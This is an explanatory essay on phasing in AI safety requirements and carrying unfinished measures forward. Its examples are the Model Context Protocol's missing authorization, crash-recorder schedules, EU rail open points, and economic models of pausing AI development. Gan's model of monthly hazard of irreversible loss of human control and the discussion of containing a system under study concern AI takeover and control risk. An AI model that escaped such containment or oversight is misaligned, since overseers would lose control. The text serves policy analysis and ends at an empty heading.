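# Phasing in AI safety measures and carrying unfinished ones into a later standard

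## What it means to phase in a safety measure

Phasing in a safety measure means making it compulsory in stages, first for some products, users or dangers and later for the others. Car regulators have long done this, and lawmakers and developers now do it with artificial intelligence. The usual reason is that a standard (a written set of technical requirements for some kind of product) is due before all the safety measures that belong in it are ready, and the products will go on sale anyway. The unfinished measures still need engineering work or an agreed test.

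A small case from AI illustrates most parts of the problem. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools such as databases and customer accounts. A server that offers tools over the internet needs to check who is calling it and what the caller may do. The first edition, Model Context Protocol (2024), had no such checks. It acknowledged the gap, mentioned "considering ways to introduce them in future", and left developers free to agree on their own checks in the meantime. The next edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), came out less than five months later with a full authorization framework.

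### Three choices when a measure is not ready

One choice is to hold the product back until the measure is ready. This gives the most protection against the new product's risks, but it requires the power to forbid the sale, which a committee that writes a voluntary standard doesn't have. Strictness can also backfire when the safety device is optional. American carmakers fit crash recorders voluntarily, and the federal rule on what the recorders must capture covers only cars that have one. When the regulator set an early date for better recorders, a manufacturers' association warned that some companies might switch their recorders off.

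The standard's writers can also issue it without the measure and not mention the gap. This is quick, but neither a buyer who reads the text nor the next committee will learn that anything is missing.

The writers can instead issue the standard with the measure listed as unfinished. It then becomes a carried-forward measure, which is a safety measure that the writers know is necessary, leave unfinished in the current standard and assign to a later one. The interim protection is whatever guards against the risk until the measure is in place. The Model Context Protocol's first edition is a weak example because it listed the gap but gave no date for closing it, and the interim protection was whatever developers chose to build.

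*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, of which 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the unprotected servers in its sample were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one was a company's customer database, with more than 5,000 records open to any caller. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a smaller audit from July 2026, in which 380 of 414 servers had some deficiency in authentication, a broader category than having no login.

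The missing chapter of the first edition may not explain all of this. The measure had been in writing for over a year by the July audit. But the June 2025 edition, Model Context Protocol (2025), still left authorization optional, and new editions spread slowly. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described that June edition as more widely implemented than the November one. Some operators would presumably have skipped the check under any edition. Zhou and colleagues suggest only that the standard's rapid evolution may help explain the uneven security. The case does show that a carried-forward measure can be added to the text fairly promptly and still be absent from a large share of the products.

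Standards bodies have formal versions of the third choice. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes Technical Specifications for work that is still under development, so that people can use them immediately and give feedback. ISO intends that a specification may later become a full standard. A related document, the Publicly Available Specification, can last at most six years before ISO must convert it to a full standard or withdraw it. This limit is useful because it prevents an unfinished document from staying provisional indefinitely.

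### Devices for putting requirements in order

"Phase-in" has a narrow official meaning in American car law. *Removing Obsolete Directives From Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2026), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, defines it as requiring a set percentage of each manufacturer's vehicles to comply in successive model years, until all of them do. The rule removes leftover reporting requirements from eleven such schedules, including those for advanced airbags, tire pressure monitors and roof strength. AI policy needs a wider sense of the term, in which a phase-in is any schedule that extends a safety requirement to more products, users or risks over time.

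Regulators can build such a schedule in several ways. Suppose a company makes a robot that lifts hospital patients out of bed, and the unfinished measure is a pressure sensor that stops the arms before they hurt anyone.

The simplest way to phase in a safety measure is to set a calendar date. For example, every lifting robot that leaves the factory after 1 January 2029 must have the sensor. A more gradual way is to require the sensor in a rising share of sales, such as a quarter of the company's robots in 2029, half in 2030, and all of them by 2032.

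Rules can also cover new products before existing ones. For example, robots that the company sells from 2029 need the sensor, while robots already at work in hospitals do not. Exempting existing products is often called grandfathering. American car law has a general exemption of this kind. Under the U.S. Code (2009), the ban on selling vehicles that fall short of the safety standards stops applying once a first buyer has bought the vehicle to use it. In the European Union, "placing on the market" triggers many product duties, as the law firm Cooley (2022) explains. The opposite of an exemption is a retrofit, which adds the measure to products or models already built or in use.

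When an owner overhauls a machine, it can be unclear whether it counts as a new one. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide*, a law firm's summary of EU guidance, explains when an altered product counts as new and must be assessed again. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and it must change the nature of the hazard or raise the risk. The altered product must also then be supplied or, under some laws, put into service. A hospital that doubled its robot's lifting strength might well lose the exemption.

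A regulator can begin with the most dangerous uses. For example, it could require the sensor in 2029 for robots that lift patients with brittle bones, and in 2031 for robots that only steady a walking patient. The EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, partly follows this pattern, and its first bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

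A trigger is an event, such as the publication of a standard or a new capability in an AI model, that makes a requirement apply. Triggers are useful when nobody can predict the date of the event, but the event may never happen, so careful rule-makers add a backstop date, when the requirement takes effect even if the event has not occurred. In the robot example, the sensor becomes compulsory when the standards body publishes a test for it, or on 1 January 2031 if no test has been published by then.

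A compliance deadline is not a backstop if it starts only when a regulator acts. In November 2021, the US Congress gave the Department of Transportation a year to write a rule for stronger rear guards on trailers and required full compliance within two years of that rule, according to a note to *§ 30111. Standards* in the U.S. Code. The manufacturers' two years began only when the department issued the rule, so a late rule would have delayed the guards, with no outer limit.

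Finally, a measure can start out voluntary and become mandatory later. The company offers the sensor to any hospital that asks for it, and two years later the law requires it on every robot. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) proposes this order for watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. Standards bodies would pick benchmarks within the first year and companies would submit to tests voluntarily. Enforcement in high-risk areas would take another two to four years. The reasoning is that a regulator cannot demand, say, 90% detection with a 1% false alarm rate until everyone measures detection the same way.

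Real schedules combine these methods, as the crash-recorder rule does. A regulation from December 2024 lengthened the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20, raised the sampling rate from two readings a second to ten, and set a single date, September 2027, for every new car with a recorder. After the industry objected, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced that date with rising shares of production that must comply: 25% from September 2028, then 50%, 75%, and 100% from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, vehicles built in stages by several manufacturers have until 2033, and anyone may comply early. The old five-second recorders provide some protection in the meantime.

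The two sides in the dispute over that delay disagreed about how much redesign the upgrade required. Parts suppliers argued that recording more data requires larger capacitors, to finish saving the recording if a crash cuts the power, and that larger capacitors mean changing the circuit board, the housing and perhaps the crash tests. A single early deadline would therefore force expensive redesigns halfway through a model's life. A safety group, Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, replied that over 99% of vehicles already had recorders and that the upgrade needed little more than minor software changes and some extra memory. If so, the schedule gives up years of better crash evidence to spare manufacturers a small amount of work. NHTSA accepted the industry's case and estimated the undiscounted saving at between $35.54 million and $89.82 million.

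Safety measures may be phased in for reasons of politics and competence as well as engineering. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for governing language models, argues that the public pays little attention to large-scale AI risks before a crisis, agencies lack technical staff, companies resist, and rules that arrive before consultation lack legitimacy. It proposes building support and skill through early successes. These obstacles may leave regulators unable to act at once, but they do not show that waiting makes the public safer.

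### Three meanings of "generation"

People often defer a measure "to the next generation", but the length of that wait can vary widely. A generation is one version of a product, an AI model or a standard, which its makers then revise or replace with a new design.

For a physical product such as a car, a round of development takes years. The suppliers in the recorder dispute said they finished the software 18 months before production, and described further 18-month windows for delivery and for testing and certification. NHTSA spread its schedule over four years so that manufacturers could add the new recorder when they were redesigning a model anyway.

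AI models turn over much faster. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted 8 flagship releases by seven leading developers in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025, and 23 in the first half of 2026. That is an average of more than three per developer in 2025, and about as many again in the next six months. The upward trend is hard to dispute, though the count is one blogger's and depends on what qualifies as a flagship, since a release may be a modest revision of the last one.

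Each standard has its own revision schedule. *Review of European Standards*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), sets a systematic review five years after publication, or earlier on request. Editions of the Model Context Protocol have come out three to eight months apart, with substantial changes. The July 2026 edition, Model Context Protocol (2026), removed the opening handshake between client and server.

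The mismatch between these lengths matters more than any one of them. Over five years, a carmaker might redesign a given car once. If a committee carries an AI safety measure forward to the next edition and that edition takes five years, the average developer in Segreto's count would release about 17 models in the meantime at the 2025 rate, or about 33 at the rate of early 2026.

### Who writes what

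A legislature sets the duty, and a regulator writes the standards and picks their dates. Congress requires, in the U.S. Code, that the Secretary of Transportation prescribe vehicle safety standards that are practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. Each standard normally takes effect between 180 days and one year after it is issued, but the Secretary may choose another date by publishing good reasons for it. The four-year schedules in car law depend on that exception. A rule can take years even when the legislature orders it. Congress called for a new crash-recorder rule in December 2015, and the regulator issued it nine years later. The safety group complained that, under the revised schedule, full compliance will come more than a decade after the original deadline for writing the rule.

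Europe relies more on standards bodies. EU product laws set broad requirements, and industry-led committees work out the technical details. According to the British government's guidance *Using harmonised standards to place CE marked products on the market*, a harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a company can use to show that its product meets the matching legal requirement. The EU's Official Journal must first publish a reference to the standard. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but one that does gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that it has met the law.

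Detailed requirements for AI have been slow to come, and *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gave an early account of why. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, but doesn't define "effectively". By contrast, the EU's specification for HIV tests, an older field, fixes the number of experiments, who performs them and the scores a test must reach. When the European Commission's research center assessed eight promising AI standards, it found all of them middling or poor in maturity and detail. One reason is that engineers can check conventional software component by component, but can judge a machine-learning system mostly by testing its behavior, which is a poor guide to how it will act in new situations. Another is that the European committees were reluctant to decide how much discrimination or loss of privacy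 is acceptable, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the mandate. When a legal duty applies before its standard is finished, companies have to guess how to comply, which tempts lawmakers to make the duty take effect only once the standard is published.

AI developers also publish safety frameworks, policies describing which safeguards they will apply as their models grow more capable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. The company alone sets the duty, what triggers it and the technical details, and it can revise all three.

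### The available evidence

The evidence on whether staging works is all indirect. It includes economic models of acting now against waiting, the texts of past rules, accident records, laboratory attacks on systems that shipped without a protection, experiments on adding safeguards to AI models, and the short history of AI laws and company policies. Among the economic models, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that developers build with the same computing power that advances AI, and examines how to pace development when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. No one has run a trial of phasing itself. A trial would need many comparable countries or companies, random assignment to adopt a measure at once or by stages, and a regulator willing to withhold a known protection from some of them. Because the gravest accidents are rare,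 the trial would have to run for years, and AI models would pass through many generations before it ended. When a rule requires a new part in a rising share of car sales, cars with and without the part are on the road in the same year. Comparing them can suggest what the part does but cannot establish it, because manufacturers choose which cars get the part first. The comparison also cannot show whether a single early deadline would have saved more lives, since no second fleet had that deadline.

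## Economic models of acting now or waiting

The harm from a delay depends heavily on how long the products stay in use. Suppose the maker of the patient-lifting robot sells 100 a year, each robot works for 12 years, and the pressure sensor arrives three years late. By then the company has sold 300 robots without it. If the company never retrofits them, they will build up 3,600 unit-years of exposure over their working lives, where a unit-year is one product in use for one year. If it retrofits them all on the day the sensor is ready, the exposure falls to about 450 unit-years, because robots sold at a steady rate will have been in use for a year and a half on average.

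Doubling the delay doubles the exposure, to 7,200 unit-years, if the robots are never retrofitted, but quadruples it, to 1,800, if they are. The increase is steeper with a retrofit because twice as many robots wait twice as long on average. A retrofit that reaches only half the robots after three years leaves an exposure of 2,025 unit-years. A gradual schedule like the one for crash recorders would put the sensor in 25% of new robots in the first year, 50% in the second and 75% in the third. Hospitals would then receive 150 unprotected robots, for an exposure of 1,800 unit-years if nobody retrofits them.

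This arithmetic treats every unit-year as equally dangerous. That is reasonable for robots of one design, but a new AI model may be much more dangerous than the one before it. The arithmetic also leaves out anything people might learn while waiting.

### The value of keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the classic argument about learning in 1974, applying it to the development of wild land. Development is irreversible, and later information may show that the land was worth more untouched. Waiting therefore has a value, called option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

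The robot maker might face a similar choice. Suppose it has two designs of pressure sensor, each costing €10 million to build in, and a hospital trial will show in a year which one works. If the company picks now, it has an even chance of picking wrong and paying twice, so its expected cost is €15 million, against €10 million if it waits. But picking now also gives an even chance of protecting the patients who use that year's robots. Picking now is therefore better only if the expected harm from a year of unprotected robots is more than €10 million.

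Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on how easily the company can retrofit the robots. The 100 robots from one year accumulate 1,200 unit-years if nobody alters them, so waiting is no longer worthwhile once the expected harm exceeds about €8,300 per unit-year. If the company can retrofit them at negligible cost when the trial ends, they accumulate only 50 unit-years, and the threshold rises to €200,000 per unit-year.

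Option value can support holding back a rule or holding back a product, depending on which step is harder to reverse. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) applies it to rules, arguing that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently later. The argument is sound if a premature rule is hard to repeal and the harm in the meantime is small or repairable. If the harm is permanent, option value instead favors holding back the product, which is closer to Arrow and Fisher's original case.

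### Lighter rules for products already in use

The economist Robert Stavins calls rules that exempt existing products, or treat them more leniently, "vintage-differentiated". His survey of the research, *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005), gives the usual reasons for them. Fitting a device to a new plant is often cheaper than retrofitting an old one, and it seems unfair to change the rules for people who have already invested. The politics also favor exemptions. Existing firms like rules that burden newcomers, and owners of old equipment can organize. California's car owners did so and defeated retrofit requirements in the 1960s, while the future buyers of new cars could not organize.

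A stricter rule for new products makes them more expensive, so people keep the old ones longer. Stavins shows this with a simple model in which a machine's upkeep costs more each year and competitive firms replace the machine when its upkeep costs as much as it earns. If annual upkeep rises by €10,000 with each year of age, and interest is ignored, firms replace a €500,000 machine after 10 years. If a safety rule raises the price of a new machine to €720,000, they wait 12 years.

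Pollution can then rise for a time, if new machines would have been cleaner even without the rule. A tighter standard for new machines makes this worse by prolonging the life of the dirtiest ones. The effect lasts longest for things that wear out slowly, such as power plants and buildings. Stavins finds that empirical studies consistently confirm that replacement is delayed and that cutting pollution costs more, but confirm harm to the environment only in some cases. One such case is New Source Review, an American program that holds new and substantially altered plants to stricter standards than old ones. In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation*, Stavins writes that the program raised costs and left the environment worse off than if firms had not faced this disincentive to invest in cleaner technology. It also led to long legal disputes over how much maintenance turns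 an old plant into a new one.

These findings may not fully apply to AI, because developers replace their main models so often that a rule can do little to extend a model's life. The perverse effect also arises only if new products would be safer than old ones even without the rule. If stronger models are more dangerous, a rule that keeps people on older ones longer may reduce risk.

### When companies expect the deadline to move

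A delay can also cause further delays, because companies prepare less for a deadline they expect to be postponed. Suppose preparing for a rule costs €10 million, and a company that is unready when the rule takes effect loses €30 million in sales. The company will prepare only if it thinks the chance of postponement is below two-thirds.

With two companies, the regulator's approach to postponement matters more than the odds. Suppose €20 million of an unready company's lost sales go to its rival, if the rival is ready. A regulator that always keeps to the date gives both companies good reason to prepare. If the regulator postpones for everyone whenever either company is unready, neither will prepare, because a company could spend the €10 million and still have the rule postponed because of its rival. If the regulator postpones only when both are unready, both will prepare. When only one company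 is ready, it spends €10 million and gains €20 million, while its rival loses €30 million. So a regulator unwilling to ban every product on the market can still preserve the incentive to prepare, provided it enforces the date as soon as one company can comply.

That assumes the companies believe the regulator. A regulator that announces a firm date may prefer not to enforce it when it arrives, and companies can foresee this. Economists call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to abandon it partway through. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, looked for such a policy for a company that is scaling up a technology of unknown danger. The company can learn about the danger by scaling up, which it cannot reverse, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. It may know more than the regulator, and the harms may affect it less than they affect society.

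Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator resets as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might allow 100 lifting robots into hospitals in the first year, and then 300 in the second if the first 100 injured nobody. They prove that no other policy does better in the worst case, whatever the company privately learns. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the best path is the one the regulator would choose, and the cap follows it. If the company knows more and goes slower than the cap, this keeps open the chance to stop, and society does at least as well. Among the policies that are also robust to the company's preferences, this is the only time-consistent one, so a company has no reason to change its behavior in the hope of a softer rule later.

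Koh and Sanguanmoo's result also holds when safety work can remove a danger over time, but less easily once the technology is in wide use. This case resembles that of a carried-forward measure. But the theorem doesn't specify how fast is too fast, and it assumes that the regulator can observe the scale and make breaking the cap prohibitively expensive. It also assumes that the company gains nothing from a technology that harms the public.

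### Four proposals for slowing AI development

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, makes more specific proposals for AI in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which sets out four options for the US government.

- **Pause:** Companies temporarily stop improving their strongest models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares of computing power:** At least 70%, say, goes to outside customers and 25% to safety research. Companies must publish the results of that research, so that nobody has much reason to disguise other work as safety.
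- **Older models for AI research:** Companies may use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier to automate their own research.
- **A cap on risk:** Outside assessors estimate each company's danger, and the government sets a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The group suggests phasing these in roughly from the simplest to the most demanding, and using only one of the two middle options. The safety minimum would have its own phase-in, starting at around 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies spent it all on making models stronger, and rising once the auditing worked. The group prefers the risk cap in principle but warns that it relies on assessors' judgment, which companies will try to influence and a hostile government could abuse. The group also concedes that 1% a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation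 rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Gan's model

The economist Li Gan tests these options in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The regulator also promises that no advance will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead.

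The model follows a developer from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The developer's computing power doubles every six months, and at full speed it devotes 50% of that power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Better models also speed up the research that produces their successors, so half of the progress comes in the last three months.

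Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which makes every later model less dangerous. The research has diminishing returns, so moving all the computing power into it, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

The danger at any moment is a hazard rate, the chance per month that catastrophe happens now if it has not happened already. It has two sources:

$$\text{hazard} = \left[\,h + k \times \text{speed of progress}\,\right] \times e^{-S}$$

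The first term, *h*, is the state hazard, the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month. The second is the step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and *k* is the step hazard per unit of progress. Both *h* and *k* can change as models grow more capable. The last factor is the protection from safety knowledge, and raising *S* by about 0.69 halves the hazard.

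Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so it leaves the total step hazard unchanged and increases the state hazard. Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to learn something. When safety research achieves nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the rule on older models raises it by 16.8 points.

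An early pause is an exception, since a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if safety research is useless. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later spends less time at the dangerous levels. This assumes that step hazard grows only in proportion to speed. If a sudden rush of progress is more dangerous than that, the benefit could disappear.

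#### How much learning the two promises require

Gan then works out whether a regulator can keep both promises. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it measures how fast danger accumulates. The ceiling is 0.0492, or a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in a month across three companies. The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.

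At Gan's central estimate of how productive safety research is, one halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to it. The learning then takes at least 17.2 months, calculated from the unrounded halving time. The time available is 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. The learning would take all 30 months if productivity were about 0.57 (17.2/30) of the central estimate. A regulator that cannot rule out productivity below that level cannot guarantee both promises under any rule. The true threshold is higher than 0.57, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the models.

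Under a *learn-then-replay* policy, the developer stops advancing for a year and puts everything into safety research. It then follows its original development path, one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the path that would have taken 50% of the total now takes 12.5%, leaving 87.5% for safety.

This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the central estimate. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy would. At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the central estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the central estimate, a gentler version with 7.5 months of initial learning also leaves about an 8% probability of catastrophe, and customers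 lose 4.1%.

The five-year average understates how severe the stricter policy is, because it combines 30 months in which customers receive nothing with the recovery afterward. Gan assumes that computing power grows 32-fold over those 30 months whatever the rule, but that growth seems hard to fund while the company has nothing to sell. Slower growth would leave less spare computing power for safety during the replay.

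A monthly ceiling also allows more total risk than it appears to. A developer that stayed exactly at this ceiling for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk only because it stays well below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan's ceiling works much like a trigger, since development waits until safety knowledge is sufficient, however long that takes. Fixed minimum shares of computing power are more like a calendar date, since they set the delay in advance and leave the risk uncertain. If safety research turns out half as productive as expected, the ceiling delays development by 25 to 33 months, depending on how Gan scales the hazard, instead of the planned 12. The delay under the minimum shares stays at 12 months.

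#### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments: the 18-month full-speed period, the 75% risk, the three companies, and the one year a rival would need to catch up. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed and the difficulty of the problem, and it offers the figures as examples.

Gan bases the central estimate of productivity on another of the group's judgments, that a good system of risk caps could cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which computing power stays constant, and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research would then have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. Gan calls the pause a modeling assumption and, in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), describes the calibrations as an illustrative scenario.

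Other forecasters put the risk much lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. Starting from a lower figure leaves the 0.57 and the 0.69 unchanged only because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. The arithmetic helps show which quantities matter. The most important is the productivity of safety research, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of research reduces the danger.

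### Safety work early or late

Postponing a safety measure to a later generation makes most sense if the later work will be better. In Gan's model, waiting has two advantages: stronger models may make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has fewer generations in which to go out of date. But all development before the pause goes without the extra protection, and pausing becomes more dangerous as models grow stronger.

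Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which a developer moves the computing power used for capability research to safety. The developer then resumes its original path a year late. The table shows how far the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75%, in percentage points.

| Safety research by the end of the period | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Fall if the pause starts at once | Fall at the best start |
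|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting helps much only when research becomes more productive and old knowledge also fades, and even then the gain is about three points. The result depends on the pace of development. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best start in that case moves to month 26 and the gain rises to about six points.

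A late pause has another weakness if the regulator has promised that a ceiling will hold in every month. At full speed the developer breaks the ceiling in month 13, so a pause in month 14 comes too late to keep the promise, however much is learned during it.

A pause can also come too early. Gan tries a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month in the case where research productivity triples and half the knowledge fades. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 stay within it. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and later ones start after the ceiling has already been exceeded. At the original ceiling, no 12-month pause of this kind works.

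Fading knowledge also weakens learn-then-replay. If half the knowledge is lost over the period, the policy needs productivity to be 1.07 times the central estimate, up from 0.69 times, so a regulator could not rely on it even if the central estimate were right. Experiments on whether safety methods carry over from one model to the next therefore matter a great deal to the case for early work.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts more weight on late work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when to launch an AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of people now alive. Waiting does harm in this model because people keep dying of ordinary causes that such an AI might cure. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching at once would give people longer lives on average than never launching, even with a 97% chance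 of killing everyone.

When safety improves with time, a delay can be worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years, because a longer wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow.

In a further version, safety work speeds up sharply once researchers can study the finished system. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is then to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When Bostrom also adds safety tests, the best policy is to launch sooner or later depending on the results rather than on a fixed date, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit changes with the evidence.

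In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says an overall judgment would also depend on other important factors. One likely factor is concern for future generations, which would presumably favor more caution because extinction would prevent them from existing. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

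Gan and Bostrom disagree about how much safety research improves with stronger models and about what makes a powerful system dangerous. In Bostrom's main model, the catastrophe comes at launch, so researchers can study the finished system for a year without adding to the risk from AI. In Gan's, the system is dangerous whenever it is running, and by about month 16 another month of ordinary safety research adds more danger than it removes. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if developers can reliably contain a system while they study it.

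The AI Futures Project, whose numbers Gan uses, also thinks that time is most valuable late, when smarter AIs can help with the safety work. Gan's main scenario favors early learning partly because it holds the productivity of research constant. But the AI Futures Project also sees practical reasons to start early. A government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may realize it is time to act only after more dangerous systems exist. Early limits would also set a precedent and give regulators practice. Bostrom worries that people will instead decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that they need.

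## How written rules carry unfinished measures forward

A postponed safety measure protects people only if somebody eventually finishes it, and whether anyone does depends partly on how the rules record the unfinished work. European rail law, American nuclear regulation and the international standards bodies all have formal ways of recording it. The rail and nuclear rules are old enough that it is possible to trace what happened to particular measures.

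### Open points in European rail law

The EU sets common technical rules for its railways in documents called technical specifications for interoperability. The 11 specifications cover subjects such as signalling, freight wagons and tunnel safety. The European Union Agency for Railways drafts them and the European Commission adopts them. Each specification has to satisfy "essential requirements", broad legal goals such as safety and reliability.

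When nobody can yet write the detailed rule that one of these goals needs, Article 4(6) of the rail interoperability directive requires the technical specification for interoperability to clearly identify the missing aspect in an annex as an open point. The legal goal still applies in the meantime. For example, a train must be reliable even though Europe has no common figure for how reliable.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016) includes open points among the cases in which national rules apply. For signalling, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1695* (2023) gave each country until 28 March 2024 to send the Agency its rules for the open points, its procedures for checking compliance and the names of the bodies that do the checking. Countries that had already sent this information did not have to send it again.

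These rules protect passengers, but they also mean that a locomotive built for five countries may have to pass five different tests, which is the problem the common specifications are meant to solve. Article 14 of the directive therefore lets a country write a new national rule only if the common specification does not fully meet the essential requirements, or as an urgent preventive measure, especially after an accident.

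The number of national rules fell from 13,459 in January 2016 to 796 in June 2024, according to the European Commission's *Progress made towards achieving interoperability of the Union rail system* (2025). This is weak evidence that the specifications have filled their gaps, since a country can also repeal a rule because it was redundant. The early figures also include the United Kingdom, which dropped out of the count after 2019. The Commission describes the clean-up as "still in its infancy".

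#### Open points and reserved documents

A specification can also lack a document without having an open point. The signalling rules refer to a long numbered list of technical documents, and some numbers are marked "Reserved" because the document is not ready. If countries need national rules in the meantime, the specification must also list the gap as an open point. Otherwise the reserved document is only a planned improvement, such as the set of standard tests for train mobile radios that the Commission intends to add once the parties agree on them.

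A manufacturer can tell from this distinction whether it has to act now. The first edition of the Model Context Protocol had no such distinction, so developers had to decide for themselves whether it was safe to wait for the missing authorization checks.

#### One open point from 2012 to 2026

The European Train Control System (ETCS) brakes a train that goes too fast or runs past the place where it must stop. The signalling specification allows random faults in the on-board equipment to let a train exceed its limits at most once in a billion hours. At that rate, a railway that runs 500 trains for 4,000 hours a year each would have one such failure every 500 years on average.

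The equipment can also fail in ways that are not dangerous in themselves. It may stop working, forcing the crew to switch off the train protection, or the driver may lose voice contact with traffic control. The specification has an entry for the average operating hours between failures of each kind, but both entries contain only the words "open point".

The missing numbers matter because a train without its protection relies on the driver and backup procedures. On the same railway, an average of 5,000 hours between failures would mean switching off the protection 400 times a year, compared with 40 times for an average of 50,000 hours. According to the specification's annex, frequent failures of this kind make the whole system less safe.

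This gap appears in *Annex II* (2012), a list of open points, under the document number Index 28. Another 2012 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, gave countries six months to report how they were handling the open points. A 2015 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, noted progress in clarifying the reliability point but did not close it. The next edition, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016), added no new open points and assumed that countries had already sent in their rules for the old ones.

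By 2023, reliability was the only open point left in the signalling annex. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) still lists it in the same words, though Index 28 no longer appears in the list of technical documents. The annex has recorded the gap for at least 14 years, but the Commission still has not set the two numbers.

The interim protection is mostly disclosure. A supplier must calculate its own reliability figures and include them in the technical file, so that railways can plan for failures. They must also monitor the equipment during its life. This may be sensible, since a quiet rural line can tolerate more failures than a crowded commuter line. But the European text would let a supplier declare a poor figure, and only a national rule or a demanding customer would stop it.

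#### How a later edition closes a point

The usual way to close an open point is to write the missing requirement into the next edition. For example, ETCS has to work out the distance a train needs to stop. Baseline 2, the older version of the system, left aspects of braking open, and Baseline 3 settled them. The 2012 list therefore marks the point as resolved for Baseline 3 but still open for Baseline 2.

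Closing an open point can also lead to an exemption for existing products. The 2015 amendment allowed the open point on safety requirements for the driver's display to be closed, and those requirements are now in one of the mandatory documents. But the 2026 edition lets a railway skip the stricter safety level when it upgrades older ETCS equipment whose display was built to no particular level, as long as it controls the hazards another way.

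A new requirement may then take years to reach the trains. Cold movement detection, which lets ETCS know whether a train moved while the equipment was off, used to be optional. The current rules make it compulsory in stages:

- **New designs:** at once, when a design includes ETCS for the first time.
- **Designs begun before late September 2023:** if the design work ends after 1 January 2028.
- **Designs already in production:** for vehicles that reach the market from 1 January 2030.
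- **Trains already in use:** never.

A train built to an old design in 2029 could therefore run for decades without it.

If a gap turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can ask the Agency for an opinion on how to handle it without waiting for the normal revision. Builders can then use that opinion to show compliance until a revised specification arrives. This helps when engineers already know the answer and the law is slow, but it does little for an open point like reliability, where experts have not settled on an answer.

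#### A backstop date that disappeared

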